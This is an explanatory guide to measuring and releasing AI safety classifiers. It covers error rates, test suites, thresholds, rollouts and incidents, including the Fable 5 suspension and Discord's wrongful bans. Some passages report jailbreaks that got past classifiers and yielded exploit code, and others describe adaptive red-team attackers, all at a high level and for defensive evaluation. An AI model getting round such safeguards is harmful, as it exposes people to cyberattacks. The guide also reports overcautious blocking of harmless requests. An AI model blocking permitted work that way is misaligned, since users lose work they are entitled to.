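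The rules also changed, and Fable 5.1 now lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, even though Anthropic accepts that some people have innocent reasons for it. Suppose the old classifier raised 100 flags and the new one raises 40 on the same traffic. If 45 of the old flags were on source-code searches that the new rules permit, the rule change accounts for 45 of the 60 removed flags and better detection for at most 15. A company could separate the two effects by labelling one sample of old flags under both sets of rules.

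Even after these changes, Anthropic expects Fable 5.1's safeguards to trigger more often than Opus 5's. The company chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking.

### Tests by outsiders

Outside testers have encountered Fable 5's classifiers in tests that weren't designed to measure them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collects their results. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, and let Opus 4.8 answer the questions that Fable 5's classifiers blocked. The combined score was 93.18%, but it fell to 55.56% when Vals AI counted every blocked question as a failure, and Fable 5 dropped from 2nd place to 94th.

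The difference of 37.62 percentage points consists of questions that the classifiers blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least 37.6% of all questions. If Opus 4.8 answered 90% of the blocked questions correctly, the classifiers blocked about 42%. Exam questions are harmless, so every one of these flags was wrong by the harm standard, but many were correct by the policy standard because Anthropic meant to block most biology and chemistry.

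The same rescoring lowered Vals AI's overall index only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. Like the average over sessions, the index did not show the very large effect on one subject.

Other testers found lower rates on broader sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw a fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its index, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, the classifiers stopped about 35% of tasks, sometimes partway through. None of these percentages estimates the rate in ordinary use, because benchmarks contain far more advanced science than daily traffic.

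Benchmarks are nonetheless a good way for outsiders to track blocks on harmless requests. Anyone can run a fixed set of harmless questions after each update and calculate the share flagged. The runs described in the article took place before the August update, so their figures are weak evidence of how the current classifier performs. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because, under Anthropic's data retention rule, Anthropic would have stored the foundation's secret questions.

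Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports that the model refused 0% of benign requests on sensitive subjects through the API and 0.34% on Claude.ai. These figures could easily mislead a reader about false positives, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The tests measured the model's own caution and excluded the classifiers, which cause the fallbacks that users complain about.

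### Notices, charges and appeals

Telling users about a block helps measure false positives, because they can then object to it. In Anthropic's apps, users see a notice when the model switches and a label showing which model wrote the answer. If they turn off automatic switching, the conversation pauses after a flag, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model.

By default, the API blocks a flagged request, and the developer has to set up any fallback. Bricken and colleagues note that the category field, which normally holds a code such as "cyber" or "bio", can be empty. Developers who count refusals by category should therefore include a line for refusals with no category, or the counts won't add up to the total.

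In June, Anthropic did not charge for the input if a classifier blocked a request before any output. According to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, it now charges for such requests on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 when the biology, distillation or frontier AI development classifiers block them. (Distillation means using one model's answers to train another.) Requests blocked by the cybersecurity classifiers are still free.

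The stated purpose of charging for blocked requests is to disrupt coordinated attacks, since an attacker who pays for every blocked attempt can afford fewer of them. Anthropic says that, as of September 2026, it charges in the categories where its false positive rates are lowest. It doesn't give the rates, and even the lowest could be high. It also doesn't say whether margin blocks count as false positives. If they don't, a toxicologist whose honest question falls inside the margin pays for a refusal that Anthropic doesn't count as an error.

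A user who disagrees with a block can report it through "Send feedback", which helps Anthropic improve its classifiers. People who regularly need blocked material can apply to one of two verification programmes, for cybersecurity or the life sciences, which relax some of the safeguards for future requests. Neither route gives the user a decision on a particular block.

An appeal gives a decision, but for one blocked question it may not be worth anyone's time, because rephrasing is quicker. Appeals matter much more when people can lose their accounts over flags, as with Discord's wrongful bans.

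Appeals are a poor way to estimate a false positive rate. Suppose a classifier makes 5,000 false positives in a month, 50 users appeal, and reviewers reverse 40 of the decisions. The reversal rate is 80%, but reviewers have found only 0.8% of the false positives. If the company made its appeal form harder to find, it would receive fewer appeals and the classifier would appear more accurate. Reversals are more useful for identifying types of error, which reviewers can then look for in a random sample.

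### What European law requires platforms to publish

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, already requires some companies to publish error rates. Providers of intermediary services, which carry or store what their users post, must report on their content moderation at least once a year, though small companies are mostly exempt. If a provider uses automated tools to moderate, the report must describe the tools and their precise purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible rate of error, and explain any safeguards.

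The article also requires an online platform to publish how many complaints it received, the grounds for them, its decisions, the median time taken to decide, and how many earlier decisions it reversed. Under Article 42, the largest platforms report every six months and break down their accuracy indicators by each official EU language.

The law was written for services such as social networks and defines content moderation in terms of material users provide. A chatbot's answers don't fit that definition well, so Article 15 may not apply to every safety classifier. It is still a useful model, particularly its breakdown by language and its figures on reversals.

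Article 15 leaves large gaps as a measurement standard because it doesn't say how to calculate the error rate and doesn't separate false positives from misses. In the earlier example, the classifier produced 5,000 false positives and 5 misses in 10 million requests. Its operator could correctly report an error rate of 0.05% of all requests, or report that 98% of the classifier's flags were wrong, so readers need to know the denominator.

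### A model monthly report

The report below covers the invented chat product from earlier sections, in the month when 9,870,000 of its 10 million requests received a complete verdict. The classifier flagged 5,000 of those. Reviewers labelled a random sample of 1,000 flags, and each row uses only the sampled flags that belong to it. The last column gives the estimated false positives per 100,000 checked requests, with a 95% interval.

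| | Checked requests | Flags | Flags labelled | False positives in sample | Margin blocks in sample | False positives per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All traffic** | 9,870,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 615 | 190 | 31 (30–33) |
| Product: chat app | 7,870,000 | 3,000 | 600 | 330 | 120 | 21 (19–22) |
| Product: API | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 285 | 70 | 71 (67–75) |
| Language: English | 9,400,000 | 4,500 | 900 | 532 | 175 | 28 (27–30) |
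| Language: Hindi | 470,000 | 500 | 100 | 83 | 15 | 88 (79–95) |
| Category: cybersecurity | 9,870,000 | 3,500 | 700 | 525 | 40 | 27 (25–28) |
| Category: biology | 9,870,000 | 1,500 | 300 | 90 | 150 | 5 (4–5) |

The two categories share a denominator because the classifier checks every request for both. The overall rate is 31, but the rate for Hindi speakers is about three times the rate for English speakers. The Hindi interval is wide because the sample contains only 100 Hindi flags, so the team should label every Hindi flag next month.

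Half of the biology flags in the sample were margin blocks, which stop harmless requests that the policy forbids. A more accurate classifier would still block these requests, so only a policy change would help those users. In cybersecurity, three-quarters of the flags were classifier errors, so retraining should help more.

The rest of the report needs the following entries.

| Entry | This month |
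|---|---|
| Versions | Policy, classifier and threshold in use, with the date of any change |
| Coverage | 98.7% of 10,000,000 requests |
| Sessions with at least one flag | 3,600 of 400,000 (0.9%) |
| Agreement between reviewers | 186 of 200 flags that two people labelled (93%) |
| Misses | 15 of 300 known harmful test cases (5%, interval 3–8%) |
| Appeals | 60 received: 45 reversed, 12 upheld, 3 undecided |
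| Median time to decide an appeal | 2 days |

The report should give the miss rate next to the false positive rate so that readers can see whether a fall in one came with a rise in the other. If the policy changes during the month, the team should label the same sample under the old and new rules and publish both results. The 45 reversed decisions are only about 1.5% of the estimated 3,075 false positives, so the report should take the error rate from the sample and present the reversals as a record of how the company treated the people who complained.

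## Testing each new version of the classifier

The monthly report lists the versions in use first because a new version can change every other figure in the report. Before releasing a new version, the team has to find out which verdicts will change, and to do that it needs a complete list of what counts as a new version.

### What needs a version number

A change to any of these components can reverse the verdict on an identical message.

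| Component | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Retraining on new examples |
| Threshold | Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 |
| Policy text | Moving an exception to the front of the document |
| Prompt template, the fixed text around the policy and the message | Swapping the letters for "flag" and "do not flag" |
| Text preprocessing | Cutting long inputs at a different length |
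| Serving software and settings | Turning step-by-step reasoning on |
| Guarded model | A new model that writes longer answers |

The team should give the whole set one version number and record that number in the decision log. If the log names only the weights, two opposite verdicts on the same message will seem to come from the same classifier.

A traditional classifier learns from labelled examples without taking the policy behind them as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that take a written policy and a message as input and return a verdict with their reasoning. The customer changes a rule by editing the policy text. OpenAI does the same in production with an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says this takes less time than retraining a classifier. A product can therefore start blocking a new kind of content without any change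 to the model's weights.

Smaller edits can also affect the classifier's verdicts. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000, and warns that adding more policies to one prompt slightly lowers accuracy. It also says the model reasons more carefully when it has to give a rationale. An engineer who asks for explanations only to improve the log may therefore change some verdicts. OpenAI's installation command specifies an exact release of vLLM, the serving program that puts prompts into the format the model expects.

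Nvidia's Nemotron classifier also accepts custom policies. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), its template inserts a default list of harms if the customer doesn't supply one. A bug that dropped the customer's policy would therefore cause no error, and the classifier would keep returning verdicts based on the default list. Turning reasoning on raised the classifier's F1 score (a measure that combines misses and false positives, where 1 is perfect) from 0.72 to 0.83 in a games scenario, but lowered it from 0.86 to 0.73 in a film scenario.

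Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested whether rewording a safety policy changes a model's verdicts. They gave four small commercial models a policy and records of AI agents' actions, and asked whether each agent had acted safely. They then reworded the policy, and three people checked that each rewrite meant the same as the original. Rewording changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the changes that occur when a model is given the same prompt twice. Moving the exceptions to the front changed the most verdicts in three of the four models. When the researchers deliberately loosened the policy, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the models do respond to changes in meaning.

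The template can matter even more. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation models, one model had 26% false positives and 6% misses on a set of ethics cases. After the researchers swapped the letters that stood for the two answers, it had 4% false positives and 46% misses.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), however, reports that two models gave the same verdict on 95% and 96% of random posts, regardless of how detailed the policy was. Most random posts are probably easy to judge, and a change in 4% of verdicts is large for a product whose classifier flags 0.05% of its traffic. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) concludes that written policies in prompts are too unstable to rely on without thorough evaluation. *Case as Judge* (2026) proposes storing past decisions as precedents and relabelling them when the policy changes.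 The precedents would then need a version number too.

A team using any of these systems should treat an edit to the policy or template as a new release and test it the same way it tests new weights.

### What goes into the regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed, versioned set of test cases that the team runs on every new version of the classifier to catch behaviour that has got worse. Here is one for the invented chat product.

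| Part | Cases | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violations | 1,000 | Misses of obvious harm |
| Benign requests near the boundary | 1,000 | Flags triggered by alarming words |
| Ordinary benign requests | 6,000 | The false positive rate in daily use |
| Past incidents | 200 | The return of a failure that the team had fixed |
| Other languages | 3,000 | Errors that the English cases hide |
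| Long inputs | 400 | Errors that depend on length |

Tests need boundary cases because ordinary traffic contains few of them. *COGNIT-Guard* tested small classifiers on Chinese legal and compliance questions, such as whether posting certain slogans would be a crime. Its main model wrongly flagged 85 of 238 harmless questions (36%) before it was trained on similar questions, and only one afterward.

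The same training lowered the model's accuracy elsewhere, from 60.3% to 56.8% on a general safety test and from 55.3% to 46.7% on offensive language. A suite with only legal questions would have shown only the improvement. Adding 458 examples from the wider range of subjects to the training data more than reversed the loss. The suite should therefore cover every category the classifier is responsible for, including those the new version was not meant to change.

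Each language needs its own test cases because a vendor's multilingual scores may measure something other than classification. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports results in 14 languages, but these are for general exam questions in a chat setting, and the paper notes that they do not directly assess classification. At the highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. A gap that large is a reason to expect classification performance to vary by language too, but it doesn't show by how much. The relevant passage should appear in different positions across long test inputs, since language models' judgements can vary with both length and position.

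Someone outside the development team should keep part of the test suite, such as a quarter of the cases, hidden from the developers, run each release candidate on it, and report only the totals. Otherwise the developers may train on the test cases, sometimes by accident. COGNIT-Guard's training and test files contained the same 28 violations until the author found and removed them. Even totals give developers some information. If they submit 50 candidates and release the one that scores best on the hidden cases, part of that score is luck, so the person who keeps the cases should limit the number of runs and regularly replace some of the cases.

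### Labels, disputes and retired cases

Two people label each case separately, citing the rule they applied and the policy version, and a third settles disagreements. If the third also finds the case unclear, the team should move it to a disputed set rather than force a label. Weng and colleagues used a similar division, with 150 clear and 150 ambiguous cases from one benchmark. Of the changed verdicts they observed, 18% to 43% were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had not changed. A changed verdict on a clear case counts as an error, but the policy's author may be able to use changes on disputed cases to find vague wording.

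When the policy changes, some labels become wrong. The team should find every case that depends on the changed rule, relabel it, and keep the old label with its dates. It should retire a case only when the classifier no longer covers that content, and archive retired cases so that it can repeat old comparisons. When OpenAI reused a set of moderation examples from 2022, it had to adapt one of its policies because the rules had since changed. If the rules and weights change together, as in Anthropic's August biology update, the team should run the suite with both the old and the new labels.

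MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes shared tests for AI systems, has written stricter rules for its jailbreak benchmark. The benchmark tests whole AI systems, but several of the rules that Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, set out also suit a classifier's suite:

- Every case belongs to exactly one category, and the written definitions are clear enough for two people to choose the same one.
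- Categories keep their meaning over time. A new kind of attack gets a new category, and old cases stay where they are.
- Testers run each request in its plain form before running the altered one, so they can tell how much the alteration matters.
- A change log records every revision of the categories.

The rules keep a change in the test set from being mistaken for an improvement in the classifier. Suppose a suite has 500 easy violations and 500 hard ones, and the classifier misses 1% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. The overall miss rate is 10.5%. If the team adds 1,000 easy violations, the rate falls to 5.75% although the classifier is the same. Reporting each category separately prevents this mistake, and so does running the old version on the new suite.

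### How many cases a claim needs

A clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks. If a classifier wrongly flags a share p of benign requests, the chance that it makes no mistakes on n random ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

This is a 95% upper bound, and statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three.

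| Cases without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 48 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

To support a claim that the false positive rate is below 0.05%, the team needs about 6,000 benign cases with no wrongful flags. With one wrongful flag it needs about 9,500, and with two about 12,600.

A good classifier can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.04%, which meets the target, it has only a 9% chance of making no errors in 6,000 cases. At 0.01%, the chance is 55%. A team that expects to be close to its target should therefore use a larger sample and allow a few errors.

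Ordinary benign cases are easy to collect, because the team can draw them at random from traffic and have people read only the flagged ones, as in the monthly report. Violations are much harder to collect in large numbers. If the suite contains 300 violations and the classifier catches them all, the team can claim only that the miss rate is below about 1%, and only for violations like those in the suite.

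The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. If the team makes 6,000 cases by writing 60 questions and rewording each 100 times, the sample may be only slightly more informative than 60 independent cases.

*An Inline Guardrail Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Dewangan and Msahli, 2026) illustrates the limits of a test with no failures. The system it describes screens messages to language models that help manage road traffic, and it let through none of 500 attacks. Dewangan and Msahli rightly say that this is no guarantee, since the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. They report that models without the system failed 3 times in 500 in the same test, which is also 0.6%, and a difference of three failures could easily be due to chance. Elsewhere, the paper gives much higher failure rates for unprotected models.

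### Comparing two versions on the same cases

Comparing the old and new versions case by case on the same test cases is much more sensitive than comparing their error totals. Suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and the new one makes 40. The new version may have corrected 12 errors and introduced 2, or it may have corrected 40 and introduced 30. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 40 to 30 about 28% of the time. Only the 12 to 2 split is therefore good evidence that the new version is better.

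McNemar's test does this calculation with only the cases on which exactly one version is right. With b for the errors that the new version corrects and c for those it introduces, the statistic is:

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

A McNemar statistic above about 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two versions were equally good. *COGNIT-Guard* compares its main model with a traditional classifier on 607 cases. The traditional classifier got 579 right, the main model got 600 right, and the reported statistic is 14.81. These figures are consistent only if the main model corrected 24 errors and introduced 3. Someone should read all three new errors before a release, because one newly missed weapons request could matter more than 24 corrected flags.

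Equal accuracy can also hide different errors. Two of the models in *COGNIT-Guard* each judged 600 of the 607 cases correctly.

| Model | False positives (of 238) | Misses (of 369) | Correct (of 607) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya-322M, the main model | 1 | 6 | 600 |
| CLM-8B, the comparison model | 4 | 3 | 600 |

At these rates, the main model would wrongly flag 42 of 10,000 similar harmless questions, and the other model would wrongly flag 168. Among 10,000 violations, the main model would miss 163 and the other 81. These rates are based on so few errors that the differences may be due to chance, but a team that looked only at accuracy would not know to investigate them.

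Some disagreements occur because a classifier doesn't always repeat its own verdict. Weng and colleagues ran each prompt three times at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness, and subtracted the remaining variation:

excess change = share of verdicts that differ between versions − share that differ between identical runs

If two versions give different results on 3% of cases, and two identical runs of the old version differ on 2%, the release accounts for about one percentage point of the difference. A case whose result changes between identical runs is probably close to the decision boundary, so it belongs in the test suite.

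### Choosing the threshold

Each new set of weights needs its own threshold, because a score of 0.42 from one version may not mean the same as 0.42 from another. The team can pick the threshold that gives the fewest misses within a limit on false positives, as Sharma and colleagues did. It should pick the threshold using cases that are not used in training or the final test. Dewangan and Msahli set the limit at 3%. The last column below is a check calculated from the two error rates, which is possible because their data had equal numbers of benign and hostile messages.

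| Threshold | False positives | Misses | Reported accuracy | Accuracy implied by the error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 98.5% | 96.3% |
| 0.42 | 2.7% | 2.0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 0.55 | 1.2% | 6.9% | 97.2% | 96.0% |

The chosen threshold is 0.42. A threshold of 0.30 produces too many false positives, and 0.55 more than triples the misses. This reasoning is sound, but the table contains mistakes. It shows more misses at 0.30 than at 0.42, which is impossible on the same cases because lowering a threshold can only add flags. Two of the reported accuracies are also inconsistent with the error rates.

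Even if the 2.7% false positive rate is correct, the classifier may still exceed the 3% limit, because the 95% interval on 1,000 benign messages is about 1.9% to 3.9%. The upper end would fall below 3% only if the classifier wrongly flagged 19 messages or fewer. A threshold also needs to be checked on the kind of traffic the classifier will handle. When the researchers tested the classifier on altered real traffic notices, the false positive rate was 3.1%, slightly over the limit, and misses rose to 4.2%.

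*COGNIT-Guard* uses a threshold to decide which cases a fast model passes to a slower, more accurate one. The threshold works only if the fast model's confidence, which runs from 0.5 to 1, is well calibrated, so that the model is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The paper penalizes each false positive more than a miss and limits average latency, rather than setting a fixed limit on false positives.

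| Confidence needed to skip the slower model | Cases sent to the slower model | False positives (of 238) | Average model time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8.3% | 6 | 11.5 ms |
| 0.80 | 33.7% | 0 | 14.3 ms |
| 0.90 | 61.3% | 0 | 17.4 ms |
| 1.00 | 100% | 1 | 21.8 ms |

The live system used 0.70, which the author had chosen on separate validation data. *COGNIT-Guard* reports a false positive rate of 0.00% for this system, but that is based on only 48 benign cases, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. The larger set in the table gives 2.5% at the same setting, and a classifier with that rate would produce no false positives in 48 benign cases about 29% of the time.

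### From offline tests to full release

The team should write its acceptance limits before it sees any results, since a small failure is easy to excuse afterwards. These would suit the chat product:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Past incidents | No misses |
| Clear violations | No more misses than the old version, and no new ones on weapons |
| Ordinary benign requests | 95% upper bound of 0.05% on the false positive rate |
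| Boundary cases, in each language | At most 1 percentage point more false positives than the old version |
| Input verdicts at the busiest hour | p99 of 300 ms |

The developers run the visible cases in the offline suite, and the keeper runs the hidden ones. Staff read every verdict on a clear case that the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong. For policy edits, OpenAI similarly recommends running the new text through the model before rollout to find definitions that are too broad.

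In a shadow run, the old version keeps making the decisions for a week while the new one scores a copy of the same traffic on separate machines. At 10 million requests a month, a week covers about 2.3 million. The counts below are invented.

| | New version flags | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 900 | 270 |
| Old version allows | 150 | About 2.3 million |

Reviewers read the 420 disagreements. Suppose they find that 250 of the 270 dropped flags were wrong and 20 were correct, and that 120 of the 150 new flags are wrong and 30 are correct. The new version then has 130 fewer false positives a week and catches 10 more forbidden requests overall, but it misses 20 that the old one caught. If any of those 20 concern weapons, the release stops. Because reviewers read only the disagreements, they don't find forbidden requests that both versions miss.

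The shadow run also measures p99 latency under real load. It can't reveal how people respond to the new verdicts, since nobody sees them.

**Small rollout.** The new version then makes the decisions for 1% of accounts. Assigning whole accounts rather than single requests keeps a conversation from switching between versions and stops a user from retrying a blocked message until it reaches the more lenient version. These accounts send only about 3,300 requests a day, so at the model report's rate of 31 false positives per 100,000 requests, the team would see about one false positive a day. This stage is therefore a much better test of the software, including timeouts, user notices and logging, than of accuracy. If it goes well, the team moves to 10%, 50% and then all accounts.

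OpenAI's guide notes that teams can compare alternative policies directly in production. This is reasonable for spam or rude language. With a weapons policy, users who got the looser version would be exposed to whatever it missed, so it is safer to run both versions during the rollout and block anything either one flags. This takes more computing and produces more false positives for a few weeks.

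A new guarded model is harder to prepare for because there is no record of how the classifier performs on its answers. OpenAI says it often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, this kind of checking used up to 16% of total compute.

The team should keep the old version ready to restore for at least 30 days. A rollback should restore the whole version at once, because nobody will have tested the old weights with the new threshold. The system should roll back automatically if p99 latency or the flag rate passes a written limit, and the team should practise this procedure. A rollback can reopen a jailbreak that the new version had closed, so before each release the team should list what the new version fixes and decide how to protect against those problems after a rollback.

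### What a fixed suite can't measure

A team that runs the same suite before every release will gradually fit its classifier to that suite. The suite contains known attacks, so it doesn't test the classifier against a real attacker, who looks for new ones and learns from each failure. Maple and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their benchmark, which covers attacks made in a single message but not those that develop over a conversation, partly because adaptive attacks are hard to test in a controlled way.

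The rule of three doesn't help here, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. Suppose a classifier misses one in 1,000 attempts at a forbidden request. A suite of 1,000 such attempts would contain about one miss, and the classifier would look excellent. But an attacker who made 400 independent attempts, the number of calls that Anthropic's automated attack test allows, would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). One who learned from the failures would probably do better. In one real case, Fable 5.1's classifiers saturated Anthropic's own test set, yet Trajectory Labs still obtained a working exploit.

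The suite is still useful because a failure is strong evidence against releasing a new version. Known attacks remain in circulation, and retraining can bring back an old weakness, as COGNIT-Guard's loss on offensive language illustrates. The objection is right, however, that a pass is weak evidence for a release.

The team can make the testing less dependent on known cases in two ways. The first is to leave one category of attack out of the training data and measure the classifier on it, which gives a rough idea of how it handles unfamiliar attacks. Dewangan and Msahli did a more limited version of this by using different attack templates for calibration and evaluation. The second is to give skilled testers, or an attacking program, the same number of hours or attempts against the old and new versions, and compare how often they succeed and how long the first success takes. The team then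 adds each successful attack to the suite as a past incident, and a few variants of it to the hidden part.

Teams running adaptive tests often use a language model to judge whether each attack worked, but its accuracy may vary with the kind of attack. For that reason, Maple and colleagues published their method without comparative results, and they plan to measure the judges' reliability separately for each family of attacks. A team comparing two versions of a classifier should have people check a sample of the judge's decisions in every attack category.

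## Responding to incidents and staffing the work

Some failures will reach users however carefully a team tests each version. A classifier incident is an event in which the classifier, or the software that acts on its verdicts, misses its written targets so badly that someone has to act before the next routine review. For example, wrongly blocking five hundred bread recipes in an hour is an incident, while a single wrongly blocked recipe belongs in the monthly report.

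### Five kinds of incident

| Kind | Signal | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Outage or slowness | Verdicts stop arriving, or the p99 rises above its limit | Apply the written failure rule, then restore or add capacity |
| Lost coverage | The guarded model's request count exceeds the number of verdicts | Close the route that skips the classifier and list the requests that used it |
| Surge of false positives | The flag rate jumps, or complaints arrive about one subject | Read a sample of flags, and roll back if a new release caused the jump |
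| Surge of misses, or a reported jailbreak | An outside report, or failures on known harmful cases | Reproduce the failure and search the logs for other accounts using it |
| Correct verdict, wrong action | The action in the log doesn't match the verdict | Stop the action and undo it for everyone affected |

Reviewers can tell a surge of false positives from a wave of attacks by reading a small random sample of flags. In the model monthly report, 61.5% of flags were false positives, so a sample of 50 should normally contain about 31 false positives. If reviewers find 45, the classifier is probably at fault. If they find 10, attackers are probably responsible, and loosening the classifier would let more attacks through. Reading 50 flags takes an hour or two, so reviewers should do it before anyone changes the threshold.

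A successful jailbreak may not change the metrics, because the classifier records the request as ordinary permitted traffic. The team usually relies on someone to report it. While the developers retrain the classifier, the team can lower the threshold for the affected category or send the whole category to a weaker model. Both measures block harmless requests, so each needs an expiry date.

If a classifier's verdict is correct but the system takes the wrong action, retraining the classifier won't help, because the fault is in other software. Anthropic's early system had an error of this kind, which let up to 128 tokens through after a flag.

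### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* collects accounts from several news organisations. Amazon took its concerns to senior US officials on Thursday 11 June. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials then spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly had 90 minutes to withdraw it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. The accounts are hard to reconcile unless the 90 minutes came at the end of longer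 talks that Anthropic had understood differently.

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the two models. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order.

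The government treated the bypass as serious. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says the administration described it as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". It adds that researchers at several companies besides Amazon had broken through the safeguards and apparently obtained information useful for cyberattacks. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the same method, though it was unclear on what evidence. Anthropic disputed this and said officials had never raised it with the company.

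Anthropic considered the bypass minor. Its first statement, quoted in The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*, called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which the government had offered only "verbal evidence". The company said the bypass had exposed a small number of simple, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after a review of more than two weeks, adds that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

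That comparison is the best public evidence of how serious the bypass was. It favours Anthropic's view, but Anthropic ran it. The more alarming claims come mostly from unnamed officials. Anthropic's description of the bypass as "routine defensive cybersecurity work" is a little generous. After restoring access, Anthropic published a list that classes exploit development as "high-risk dual use", which Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. At least one output therefore seems to have gone beyond the safety margin, even if an attacker could have got the same code elsewhere.

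Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure doesn't indicate how well it handles variations on that technique. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. Researchers at CAISI, the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

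On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the department had lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after being unavailable for about 18 days. The error budget for a 99.9% availability objective would allow that much downtime over about 50 years.

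The response in those first days in June depended on how quickly the company could judge a report from outside and what it could switch off, even if its classifier team met all its latency and coverage targets. Anthropic withdrew the whole model because it couldn't separate users by nationality. A company that has prepared smaller steps, such as sending all cybersecurity requests to an older model within minutes, can offer them while it and officials argue about severity. It is unknown whether officials would have accepted such an offer in June.

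### The Discord bans

In early July 2026, users of the chat platform Discord complained that it had banned them for posting chessboards and screenshots of Minecraft, a video game. One said that the platform had accused him of posting child sexual abuse material, as Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reported. Discord explained the fault in a thread on X, which donn, in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, copied to a discussion forum. By the company's account:

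1. Its software compares uploads with known harmful material, and it flagged harmless images that looked similar.
2. The software should then have paused the user's uploads while a member of the Trust & Safety team reviewed the image.
3. A bug made it ban the account instead.
4. Staff reviewed the images and cleared the accounts, but the same bug stopped the software from lifting the bans.

So staff carried out the planned review only after the ban, and their decision had no effect. *Incident 1585* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, gives the same sequence. Dellinger notes that Discord avoided calling the system "AI", although the company has written elsewhere about using machine learning to find such material. Whether the system counts as AI matters little here, because a matching system also needs a similarity threshold and produces false positives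 for the same reasons.

The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and the start of July, and another 200 over the following weekend. Before that weekend, it banned roughly 130 people a day if it began on 1 May, and more if it began later in the month. The weekend that finally forced a response was therefore no worse than average. It stood out because the images were all grids, which gave users a pattern to recognise and joke about. The company hadn't noticed the thousands of earlier bans, which involved images with less in common.

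A flag-rate alert would probably not have helped. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so 8,400 bans affected about one account in 24,000. A better check compares the reviewers' decisions with the state of each account:

accounts that reviewers have cleared but that are still banned = 0

A program could run this check every hour. Even one such account means there is a fault, and in this case the program could have found one as soon as reviewers cleared the first image in May. The program also doesn't have to judge whether an image is harmful, because the reviewers have already done so.

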